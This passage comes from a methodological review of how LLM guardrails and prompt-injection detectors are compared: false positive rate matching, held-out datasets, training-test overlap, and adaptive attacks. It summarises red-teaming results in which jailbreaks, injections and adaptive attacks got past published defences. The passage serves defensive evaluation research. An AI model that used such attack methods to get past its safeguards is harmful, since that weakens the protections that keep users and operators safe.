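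The choice of harmless requests used to set the threshold can change which method looks better. Jacob and colleagues trained one version of their detector with chatbot conversations and another without, and set both thresholds on harmless requests from applications such as text summarisers. At an FPR of 0.05% on those requests, the version trained without conversations detected 70.9% of prompt injections and the version trained with them detected 53.7%. But at the same thresholds, the version trained without conversations blocked 0.32% of harmless chatbot conversations, compared with 0.06% for the other. A company that runs a summariser and a company that runs a chatbot should therefore choose different versions, although a table of detection rates at a matched FPR would show only one as better.

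Anthropic's researchers ran into the same problem with classifiers built for deployment. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set a probe and a separate small language model to the same 0.1% false positive rate on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. The two stopped nearly the same share of attacks, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so scientists are the harmless users most at risk of a false alarm. An average over general conversations hardly represents them.

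Reporting the FPR for each source separately largely answers this objection. *PIShield* (2025) lists it for each harmless benchmark, and several injection detectors have extremely high rates on two of them, Musique and NarrativeQA, which consist of long texts. A reader who wants to protect a document-processing system can rule those detectors out, whatever their average rates. An evaluator could also set each threshold so that no source exceeds the target FPR, but then the most difficult source would determine the threshold for all the others.

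None of this helps with a source of harmless prompts that the evaluator never thought to include. Equal false positive rates on a test set are evidence of equal rates in deployment only to the extent that the test set's harmless prompts resemble the deployment's traffic.

### Defences with nothing to adjust

Some guardrails return only a yes or a no, so they have a single operating point. Others return a score but can't reach the target FPR with it. Jacob and colleagues tried to run the first version of ProtectAI's detector at an FPR of 0.1% and found that only a threshold of 1.0, which blocks nothing, kept the rate that low, probably because too many harmless prompts had scores indistinguishable from the maximum. They recorded a detection rate of 0%. That result is fair at 0.1%, but it doesn't show how useful the detector is at 1%, where it detected 7%.

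The usual solution is to match the adjustable method to the fixed one. Hu and colleagues did this with Self-Reminder, a defence that adds instructions to the model's prompt. On Llama 2, Self-Reminder refused 13.4% of harmless test prompts and 82.0% of attacks. They then set Gradient Cuff's target FPR to 13.4%, and on the test prompts it refused 7.0% of the harmless ones and 96.8% of the attacks. The FPRs did not match, but this does not affect the ranking because Gradient Cuff did better on both measures. Matching is only needed when one method has the higher detection rate and the other has the lower FPR.

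When there are several fixed baselines, pairwise matching can't produce a single ranking. Fomin's probe appears at false positive rates of 0.4%, 3.0% and 4.4%, one for each competitor, so PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard, for instance, are never compared at the same rate.

A judge built from a language model can have several operating points, one for each wording of its prompt. Fomin tried four wordings on indirect attacks, and the judge's detection rate ranged from 11% at an FPR of 1.4% to 93% at an FPR of 18.9%. The wording that produced the 93% rate told the model to act as a security analyst, and with it the judge blocked 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. With a wording that included three examples, the judge detected 46.0% of attacks at an FPR of 3.5%, while the probe detected 68.2% at about the same FPR.

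An evaluator can reach rates between two such points by sending a random share of prompts to each version. Another wording, which mentions indirect injection by name, detected 23.5% at an FPR of 0.5%. Sending half the prompts to this version and half to the one with examples would give an FPR of 2.0% and a detection rate of about 35%. Few operators would want a guardrail that chooses between versions at random, since an attacker could try again, but the calculation lets an evaluator compare a fixed guardrail fairly at an FPR it doesn't produce on its own.

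Often a score is available after all, as with the token probability that Inan and colleagues read from Llama Guard. Zhang and colleagues ask a language model to grade a prompt from 0 to 100, once for maliciousness and once for benignness. Each time, they average the 101 possible grades, weighted by the model's probability for each one, rather than having it write a number. This average changes smoothly as the probabilities change. They then average the maliciousness grade with the reversed benignness grade and, by default, block any prompt that scores above 50.

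The FPR also misses some of the harm that a defence does to ordinary users, such as making the model's answers less accurate. In Hu and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM refused no harmless prompts on Vicuna, but Vicuna's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 30.3% with SmoothLLM, compared with 46.2% with Gradient Cuff and 48.7% with the perplexity filter. Defences that change the prompt or the answer can therefore do different amounts of harm at the same FPR, so comparing them also requires a measure of ordinary performance.

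### Which rate to match at

The targets in use differ by a factor of 100.

| Study | Harmless data used to set thresholds | Target FPR | Rate measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Validation prompts from a public chatbot comparison site | 5%, or 1% in one experiment | At the 5% target, 2.2% on Llama 2 and 3.4% on Vicuna, from 100 test prompts |
| Jacob and colleagues | The evaluation data | 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05% | Close to the target by construction |
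| Fomin | The evaluation data | The baselines' own rates: 0.4%, 3.0% and 4.4% | Equal by construction |
| Cunningham and colleagues | WildChat | 0.1% | 0.036% to 0.073% of production queries |

The target false positive rate (FPR) matters because most guardrails lose detection quickly as it is lowered. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff detects 74.3% of attacks with a 5% target and 53.6% with a 1% target. Jacob and colleagues found that Meta's first PromptGuard detected 22.8% of their injections at its default threshold, where its FPR was 2.9%, and 12.8% when they lowered the FPR to about 1%. Meta had reported 71% detection at a 1% FPR on its own data, so detection rates from different papers are not a matched comparison even at the same FPR.

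Rankings can change too. Jacob and colleagues ran every detector at all four of their targets:

| Detector | AUC | 1% FPR | 0.5% FPR | 0.1% FPR | 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield (their own) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

PromptGuard has the higher AUC, but InjecGuard detects more attacks at false positive rates (FPRs) of 1% and 0.5%. PromptGuard is ahead at 0.1% and behind again at 0.05%. The results at these two lowest rates should be read with some caution. The evaluation data has about 24,000 prompts, including malicious ones, so an FPR of 0.05% corresponds to fewer than 12 harmless prompts, and a few unusual ones could reverse the order of the two detectors. PromptShield's lead is far too large to be reversed this way, though its training data came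 from the same project as the test data.

Authors who choose the target false positive rate after seeing such a table can still pick the one that suits them. They can avoid this by fixing the target in advance or by reporting results at several targets, as Jacob and colleagues did.

A research target of 5% would be hard to justify in production. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's first such system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Cunningham and colleagues thought even this increase limited whether the system could be deployed. Their own final version flagged 0.05% of queries when they ran it on real traffic for a month from December 2025.

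The two figures count different things, so the nearly eightfold difference between them doesn't measure how much refusals fell. One is an increase in refusals over a sample of conversations, and the other is a share of individual queries. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers, and report that it refused 0.073% of queries in production traffic. The final version refuses about a third fewer.

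Their results also show that systems matched on public data can refuse real users at different rates. They set the rebuilt system and its first successor, a single classifier that reads prompt and answer together, to 0.1% on WildChat. On production traffic, the rebuilt system refused 0.073% and the successor 0.038%. If each of the rebuilt system's two classifiers was set to 0.1% separately, that alone could explain the difference. The successor ranks higher either way, because it also had fewer serious failures, with 0.009 per thousand attempts by hired testers compared with 0.019 for the rebuilt system.

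The final version is harder to rank against the system just before it, in which a classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The final version refused more production queries (0.050% against 0.036%) but had a lower rate of serious failures. The testers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final version and five in 569,000 on the earlier one. At the earlier system's rate, one would expect between one and two in 198,000, so the apparent gain in robustness could be chance. The final version's reduction in compute, by a factor of about eight, is much clearer.

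At rates this low, it is also hard to tell which refusals are false positives, because nobody has labelled all of a company's traffic and some of the refused queries are real attacks. If 1 query in 5,000 were an attempt to get help with a weapon and the classifier caught them all, they would account for 0.02 of the 0.05 percentage points. Researchers who calibrate on public conversations have the same problem, so they usually filter the data first. Jacob and colleagues removed every conversation to which OpenAI's moderation model gave a toxicity score above 1%. A filter this strict probably also removes harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, where false alarms are most likely, which would make the measured FPR too low.

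## The view that defences should be tested on data sources they were not built on

Comparing two guardrails at the same false positive rate can still be unfair if only one of them was trained on prompts like those in the test. Some researchers therefore want every test prompt to come from a source that was not used to build any of the defences.

People who hold this view worry that a classifier can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Each public dataset usually has one format, and many contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. In the collection that Fomin assembled, six datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. One of the malicious ones, Mosscap, consists of attempts to extract a password, and Fomin put the same system prompt, with the same password, in front of every attempt. One of the harmless ones consists of Enron emails. A classifier that flags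 the password text and passes anything laid out like an Enron email would be right about both datasets without having learned anything about attacks. If the developer then tested it on a random fifth of the same data, the test prompts would contain the same password text and email headers, and the classifier would score perfectly.

A shared format can also inflate the scores of guardrails that the evaluator did not train. In Fomin's tests, three text classifiers (PromptGuard 2, ProtectAI's detector and Deepset's) each flagged all of the more than 10,000 password attempts in Mosscap. All three read the conversation as plain text, including its system prompt. They may have recognised every attack, or they may have reacted to the one passage that all the prompts share, an order never to reveal a secret. Testing them on harmless questions with the same system prompt would show which explanation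 is right, but Mosscap has no such questions.

### Five ways to split the data

Researchers can hold back random prompts, harmful requests, attack types, whole datasets or everything after a certain date for testing. Each choice leaves the training and test data with something in common.

| Held back for testing | What training and test data can still share |
|---|---|
| Random prompts | Source, format, attack templates, harmful requests and labelling rules |
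| Harmful requests | Source, format and attack templates |
| Attack types | Source, format and harmful requests |
| Whole datasets | Attack types, and requests that one dataset borrowed from another |
| Everything after a date | Whatever stays constant over time, such as the platform, its users and older attacks still in circulation |

Randomly split training and test sets overlap more than they seem to, because the same request often appears in several datasets under different attacks. The training sources of Zizzo and colleagues include 520 GCG prompts, 520 prompts from another attack called AutoDAN, and 512 plain AdvBench requests. AdvBench has about 520 requests, so the three groups probably overlap almost completely. If so, and if 64% of each group went into training at random, a request in a GCG test prompt would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.36²) of also appearing in training in at least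 one of its other two forms. Removing duplicate prompts does not prevent this, because each attack adds its own text to the request.

Splitting by harmful request does prevent it. HarmBench has 400 text requests, and *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) counts 320 of them as HarmBench's test set, which apparently leaves 80 for development. This split protects a comparison only if later evaluators keep to it. Fomin tested on all 400, so a guardrail tuned on the other 80 would have been tested partly on requests used to tune it.

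Holding back an attack type from training shows whether a defence can recognise a new technique, but not whether it works on prompts from a new data source. TaskTracker, an earlier detector that also reads a model's activations, was evaluated this way, but Fomin points out that its training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

Splitting test data by date is useful when a guardrail's training data is secret. Outsiders cannot retrain the guardrail with a given dataset left out, but they can test it on prompts written after its release, which cannot have been in its training data. Nearly identical older prompts still could have been.

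### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's collection has 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are malicious. He merged the smallest into Mosscap, which left 17. For each dataset $D_i$ in the collection $\mathcal{D}$, he trained his logistic-regression probe on the other 16 and tested it on $D_i$:

$$\mathrm{LODO}_i = \mathrm{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\; D_i\right)$$

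This is called leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. For comparison, he also ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which divides the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation, 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide, and 0.912 under LODO. The probe therefore ranks a malicious and a harmless prompt in the wrong order for about one pair in 250 in cross-validation and one in 11 under LODO.

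| Model that supplies the activations | Cross-validation AUC | LODO AUC | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four models score within 0.3 points of each other under cross-validation but spread over 9 points under LODO. The last gap contains an error, since the two AUCs beside it differ by 16.9 points. Fomin used LODO accuracy, and therefore the test data, to choose the layer and token position for the Gemma and Qwen models. This probably makes their LODO results slightly too good and the gaps slightly too small.

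The loss varies greatly from one dataset to another. These are the probe's accuracies on the six datasets with official test sets:

| Dataset | Accuracy on the official test set | Accuracy with the dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
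| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different prompts. For Mosscap, the official test set has 27,728 prompts and the LODO test has 10,114. The deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so chance could produce its gap of 2.5 points. Neither problem could explain gaps of 16 to 25 points on thousands of prompts.

The drop in AUC probably overstates how much worse the probe becomes at telling attacks from harmless prompts. LODO produces 17 classifiers, and the pooled AUC puts all their scores on one scale. If one classifier's scores run higher than another's, the pooled AUC falls even when each classifier ranks its own test prompts perfectly. Since Fomin found that the best threshold differs widely between datasets, some of the drop must come from this. But the probe also ranks prompts poorly within some datasets. Among the datasets with both kinds of prompt, the AUC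 ranges from 0.994 on safeguard to 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables.

It is also hard to predict which sources a defence will fail on. InjecAgent is a set of attacks hidden in the outputs of software tools. The probe detected 98.9% of them using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, but none using activations from the smaller Qwen model.

### Does the classifier learn the source?

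A classifier can exploit the source of a prompt only if the source can be predicted from the activations. Fomin showed that it can by training another logistic regression to predict which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time on the raw activations that the main probe uses, and 96.6% of the time on activations re-expressed by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks them into many features, few of which are active at once. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right 14% of the time.

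To see whether the attack classifier relies on such information, he measured how much of each feature's weight survives when a dataset is missing from training. If feature $j$ has weight $w_j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ without dataset $i$, its retention is the lowest ratio over all datasets:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

One feature kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below one half, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. Their share ranges from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7. A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains attacks in tool outputs, a feature that recognises such attacks will lose its weight without that dataset, even though it detects real attacks.

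Removing the supposed shortcuts did not help. When Fomin deleted the 14 features, the average AUC on mixed datasets changed by 0.1 points. When he removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identify the dataset, LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions barely changed it. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks in emails, but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Information about the source seems to be mixed with information about the attack. None of seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets, gained more than 0.7 points.

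Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. An unfamiliar dataset has different attacks as well as a different format, and a classifier can fail on it for either reason. The practical conclusion is the same either way, because an operator will also meet new attacks in new formats.

The measured gap depends on which other datasets are in the collection. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together rather than one at a time, accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%. Both are lists of plain harmful requests, so the probe could still learn from one when only the other was missing. Accuracy on LLMail, however, rose by 9.9 points when the other two sets of indirect attacks were also left out.

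Duplicate prompts can also appear in both the training and test data. An audit of the collection found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them in datasets that contain only harmless prompts. LODO does not eliminate this leakage, contrary to what Fomin writes, because a prompt that appears in two datasets stays in training when one of them is left out. But he is right that removing the duplicates would probably widen the gap, since they make the LODO test easier.

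He states several other limits. LODO understates the loss that an operator would see if the datasets were all made in similar ways, and it can err in either direction if they don't resemble real traffic. It does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt. It also requires training a new classifier for each dataset, which takes minutes for logistic regression but may be impractical for a large fine-tuned model. Finally, LODO tests a training method. It never tests the classifier that an operator would install, which is trained on all 17 datasets.

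### Known and unknown training data

Evaluators can hold out a dataset only from defences they train themselves. Zizzo and colleagues trained four of the classifiers they tested. Those four are the only ones known to have been trained on the main test set's sources, and the only ones for which the out-of-distribution sources are certain to be new. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published detection rates and precision.

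| Guardrail | AUC: main / out-of-distribution | Main test set: detection at FPR | Out-of-distribution: detection at FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained by the evaluators** | | | |
| DeBERTa | 0.996 / 0.976 | 96.3% at 0.4% | 91.0% at 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | 0.994 / 0.969 | 85.9% at 0.3% | 75.5% at 1.2% |
| BERT | 0.994 / 0.945 | 91.7% at 0.5% | 74.7% at 3.1% |
| Random forest | 0.990 / 0.951 | 61.8% at 0.1% | 39.6% at under 0.1% |
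| **Taken as supplied** | | | |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | none | 91.6% at 1.9% | 94.4% at 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | none | 73.3% at 0.8% | 49.7% at 2.2% |
| LangKit injection detection | 0.863 / 0.954 | 40.6% at 1.9% | 65.4% at 1.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.569 / 0.772 | 21.7% at 0.6% | 55.1% at 1.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.864 / 0.905 | 17.1% at 0.1% | 7.4% at 0.1% |

On the main test set, DeBERTa detects more attacks than IBM's Granite Guardian and blocks fewer harmless prompts. On the out-of-distribution data, Granite Guardian detects more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts, so neither is clearly better. Testing only on the main set would have made DeBERTa's lead look more certain than it is.

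The AUCs of the four trained classifiers are 2 to 5 points lower on the out-of-distribution set than on the in-distribution set, while those of the three supplied guardrails that return a score are all higher. If both sets were equally new to the supplied guardrails, their gains would mean that the out-of-distribution data is easier, and that unfamiliar data lowered the trained classifiers' AUCs by more than the measured 2 to 5 points. But the supplied guardrails may have been built on data that is closer to the out-of-distribution set. LangKit's detector compares each prompt with stored examples of known jailbreaks, and its makers do not list those examples. Part of the out-of-distribution data comes from Jailbreakchat, a public collection. If some of the jailbreaks in that data were also among LangKit's stored examples, the overlap would raise its AUC.

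Even so, the small classifiers perform well on the out-of-distribution data. GPT-2 has a higher detection rate and a lower false positive rate (FPR) than ProtectAI, LangKit and Llama Guard 2. Azure's service, which detected 58.5% at an FPR of about 0.3%, may still suit an operator who needs very few false alarms. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that either public data covers the variety of jailbreaks well enough, in which case a small classifier can compete with a large model, or it is too narrow to reveal the large models' advantage. Their out-of-distribution set gives some support to the second explanation, because one of its sources, MaliciousInstruct, is a list of plain malicious instructions, and the training data already contained several such lists.

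Testing on unseen sources also doesn't account for how quickly simple classifiers can be retrained. The random forest loses a third of its detection rate on new data, but Zizzo and colleagues note that it trains fast enough for an operator to keep updating it with new datasets. For an operator who retrains every week, performance on familiar sources may be more relevant.

### A large drop on new prompts

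An evaluator can also write new prompts instead of reserving an existing dataset. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten downloadable guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 that he created for the study. A guardrail should refuse 135 of the new prompts and allow 10. Many of the new prompts disguise a request as academic research or a company's security test. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop in the comparison, 6.5 points. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts.

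These gaps partly reflect the different shares of harmless prompts in the two sets. His overall totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, or 38%, compared with 7% of the new ones. (The rows of his source table add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445, but the totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts fit the published accuracies.) A guardrail that approves nearly every prompt will therefore be more accurate on the public set, even if it detects harmful prompts equally well in both.

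The published figures allow a fairer comparison. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Between 0 and 10 of those were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones. It caught 767 harmful prompts in all, which leaves between 718 and 728 of the 800 public ones. The same steps give the other rows:

| Guardrail | Accuracy: public / new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
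|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% / 33.8% | 90% to 91% | 29% to 36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% / 41.5% | 84% to 85% | 37% to 44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% / 24.8% | 21% to 22% | 19% to 27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% / 49.7% | 49% to 51% | 46% to 53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop of 53 to 62 points is real. LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent loss of 26 points largely disappears, because it catches about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Granite Guardian's small gap mostly reflects poor performance on both sets, and it also failed to approve about a third of the harmless prompts. A small gap is therefore a bad reason to choose a guardrail. WildGuard has one of the largest gaps, yet it caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts as Granite Guardian and approved 92% of the harmless ones.

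Granite Guardian's low score may be partly due to the test itself. Young reports that it blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed only 12.5%. If both figures are right, the remaining 38% produced no usable verdict. He also found that in 11.1% of cases the model answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it.

### Contamination, difficulty or different labels?

Young suggests the public prompts may have been in the guardrails' training data. This is plausible because 500 of them come from a collection of jailbreaks that people used in 2022 and 2023, well before the newest guardrails appeared. He says his data cannot prove this, and that a change in the kind of prompt or a real lack of ability could produce the same gap.

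His examples give good reason to take those alternatives seriously. The public examples are open requests for malware or a phishing email. One of the new ones is a question about how a company detects gradual damage to its machinery, and another is a request for a refund after the return period because the customer's grandmother has died. A guardrail built to detect violence, weapons or hate is not meant to block a plea for a refund. The "boundary cases" include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and the error table lists 88% of the verdicts on this group as harmful prompts wrongly allowed. Many people would say the guardrails were right. The annotators agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that does not mean they applied the same rules as the guardrails' developers.

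Young also wrote the prompts to test framings he expected to work, as he acknowledges. They would be harder than an average public prompt even for a guardrail that had seen neither set.

To separate these explanations, an evaluator could cross the age of the request with its framing:

1. Take public requests, and have people write new ones on the same subjects in the same plain style.
2. Put both groups into the professional framings that Young used, and keep the plain versions too, which makes four sets.
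3. Have annotators who don't know which requests are new label all four sets by each guardrail's own published policy.
4. Compare detection rates between old and new requests within each framing, and between framings within each age group.

If contamination explains the drop, scores will be much higher on plain public requests than on plain new ones. If the framing explains it, scores will be similar on the two plain sets and lower on both framed sets. If the labels explain it, much of the gap will disappear at step 3. With 135 prompts in each set, the uncertainty on a difference between two sets is at most about 12 points either way, which is small enough for this test to explain a drop of more than 50 points.

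If the evaluator can train the guardrail, a more direct experiment is to train it twice, once with the public prompts and once without, and test both versions on those prompts. The difference between their scores is the effect of contamination, because the difficulty and the labels stay the same.

*GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a much larger set of new prompts, also has the labelling problem. Kang, Chen and colleagues extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and education. They used language models with weak safety training to write prompts that break each rule, then had harmless counterparts written on the same topics. Because harmful and harmless prompts come from the same process, the source alone is a poor guide to the label, which removes the shortcut found in single-class datasets.

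But a guardrail may not have been designed to enforce these rules. OpenAI's text moderation service had an F1 score of zero on both the finance and the law prompts, while a small Granite Guardian model reached 0.90 on finance. The finance rules cover matters such as insider trading and money laundering, whereas OpenAI's service screens for content such as hate, violence and self-harm. The zero matters to a bank, but it is not evidence that the service had memorised its earlier tests.

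### Training data that returns in benchmarks

Evaluators can sometimes check for overlap between training and test data by reading what developers disclose. GuardBench (Bassani and Sanchez) has 40 datasets, and its results table marks a score with an asterisk if the model was trained on that dataset's training split. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guardrails on prompts from four public datasets and reports no check for overlap.

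| Guardrail | Training data disclosed | Overlap with test data |
|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge (Mistral version) | BeaverTails, Toxic Chat, LMSYS-Chat-1M | BeaverTails and Toxic Chat in GuardBench, both marked |
| Toxic Chat T5 | Toxic Chat | Toxic Chat in GuardBench, marked |
| ToxiGen HateBERT and ToxiGen RoBERTa | ToxiGen | ToxiGen in GuardBench, not marked |
| Detoxify (three versions) | Jigsaw's collections of online comments | None by name in GuardBench |
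| MD-Judge v0.2 (InternLM2 version) | Not listed by Harsh and colleagues | Unknown; they test on BeaverTails, which the Mistral version trained on |
| Classifiers trained by Zizzo and colleagues | AART, Do-Not-Answer, AdvBench, XSTest and others | All four named datasets are in GuardBench, which did not test these classifiers |

A guardrail can benefit greatly from this kind of overlap even if it never saw the test prompts themselves. MD-Judge was trained on one part of Toxic Chat and tested on another, as happens with a random split. MD-Judge is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and Bassani and Sanchez also tested an ordinary Mistral chat model with MD-Judge's list of forbidden content in its prompt. On the two datasets that MD-Judge had trained on, its F1 scores were 0.816 and 0.887, compared with 0.671 and 0.740 for the chat model. On the other 34 English datasets, MD-Judge scored higher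 on 17, the chat model on 16, and they tied on one.

This suggests that fine-tuning helped most on familiar sources. The evidence is not conclusive, because MD-Judge also leads by a wide margin on some other sources, such as 0.739 to 0.367 on a set of cybersecurity prompts. Still, MD-Judge would have clearly won in a table limited to BeaverTails and Toxic Chat, but the result is close to a draw across the wider set of sources.

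New datasets in a benchmark sometimes draw on existing sources. Of the five GuardBench datasets that IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes as completely new, four are machine translations of English prompts from existing datasets, and the fifth consists of new answers to existing questions. A guardrail trained on the English originals would have an advantage on the translations too. Bassani and Sanchez also deliberately left jailbreak datasets out of GuardBench and kept only the plain harmful requests, although the article presents the benchmark as a measure of how well guardrails detect jailbreaks.

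According to IBM Research, Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench's public leaderboard. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B came third there, but seventh of ten in Young's study. One of its developers was pleased with how well the models did on benchmarks that the team had not tested them on. But a team can train on a dataset without testing on it, and IBM's article describes the training data only as examples labelled by people and synthetic examples from internal attacks on older models. Because the article does not name the training datasets, outsiders cannot tell which of GuardBench's 40 datasets were new to the guardrail.

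## The view that each defence should face attacks adapted to it

Prompts from a new source may be unfamiliar to a guardrail, but usually nobody wrote them with that guardrail in mind. Real attackers can try a defence, see what it blocks and change their approach. Some researchers therefore think a fair test must include adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

A fixed set of jailbreaks measures how well a defence resists past attacks. People who build a new defence have usually read about those attacks and often design the defence to stop them. This gives new defences an advantage over old ones. If a defence from 2026 and a baseline from 2023 both face jailbreaks published in 2024, only the developers of the newer defence could have studied them.

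Random testing also tends to miss rare failures, whereas an attacker will search for them and needs only one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

### A principle from research on adversarial examples

The principle comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning system err, such as slightly altered images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified. If the developers change the defence, they need a new attack that accounts for the change. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to an evaluation on test data. By the same logic, an attack that developers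 used to repair their defence has become validation data, and they need another attack to measure how well the repaired defence works.

When Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidance, other researchers had quickly shown that most published defences rested on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. They argue that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because the people who made those attacks tuned them against earlier defences. They ask evaluators to state a threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities) and to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence may rely on a secret only if its operator can easily replace the secret and attackers can't extract it with queries. For SmoothLLM, the attacker would know how many copies of a prompt it makes and what share of characters it alters, but not which characters it will alter next.

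Attackers also have to stay within the threat model. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside it may be useful research but does not refute the developers' claims. They add that two defences can be ranked only under the same threat model. An evaluator who ranks a perplexity filter against a general-purpose guardrail therefore has to choose one threat model for both.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences and developed attacks for each. Its stated aim was to check the original evaluations, and it notes that the underlying techniques may still have some merit. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks to overturn the reported results of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. It criticises the common practice of reusing a fixed set of known jailbreaks, and recommends that evaluations include both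 human and automated attackers.

### The same attacker for every defence

Adapting an attack to only one of the defences can make a comparison less fair. If researchers design a strong attack for each baseline but test their own defence on old prompts, their defence will almost certainly win. In a fair comparison, attackers have the same access, number of attempts, computing power and expert effort against every defence, including the baselines.

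An attacker who can read a guardrail's scores learns more from each attempt than one who sees only refusals. Companies don't publish the weights of their commercial guardrails. An evaluator comparing commercial guardrails with downloadable ones can restrict every attacker to ordinary queries, or report separate results for each level of access.

Giving attackers the same computing power against every defence lets evaluators compare how much is needed to break each one. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) expresses jailbreak risk as a function of the attacker's computing power, and distinguishes attacks that are possible from those that are feasible. Two defences may both fail eventually, but an operator would prefer the one that takes a hundred times as much computing power to break.

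Expert effort is the hardest to equalise. Spending the same number of hours on each defence may not produce equally thorough attacks, because the attackers first need a working copy of the defence. Carlini and colleagues report that, in one analysis of defences from a 2018 conference, researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. A baseline with public code may therefore face a more thorough attack than one without.

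Older defences have also had more time to attract attackers. If a defence originally claimed 99% accuracy under attack and later work reduced this to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say that new papers should report 80%. This stops authors from relying on disproved claims, but it can still favour a new defence, which may have faced only a few weeks of attacks by its own developers, while other researchers have had years to attack the baseline.

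### CASCADE's five fairness rules

Luo and Han wrote explicit fairness rules for CASCADE, their comparison of 19 attacks and 15 defences:

1. All attackers have the same capabilities. They can write a single prompt and see the model's answer, but not its internal workings.
2. Attacks of the same kind get the same number of queries to the target model. The budget is 5, 15, 36 or 80, depending on the kind.
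3. Defences first have to preserve the model's usefulness. Within each comparable group, only the four that rank highest on ordinary requests go on to face attacks.
4. Each attack keeps its budget from the first stage when it faces the defences.
5. The final recommendations balance security, usefulness and efficiency.

The query budgets don't count work that attackers do beforehand. The DSN attack, for example, uses strings that Luo and Han optimised on Vicuna and Llama 2, which were also among the target models. On those two models, the attack benefited from access to weights that the attacker supposedly can't see. DSN succeeded for 97% of harmful goals on Llama 2 but only 30% on Llama 3.

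The rules don't cover how to tune the defences, so the third rule is applied to each one at whatever settings it has. Luo and Han ran SmoothLLM with 10% inserted characters and its other settings at their defaults. It missed the top four in its group and was never attacked. The same happened to a perplexity filter that checks prompts in windows of ten tokens. A higher threshold would have made that filter block fewer ordinary requests and might have kept it in the comparison.

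### How much repeated attempts matter

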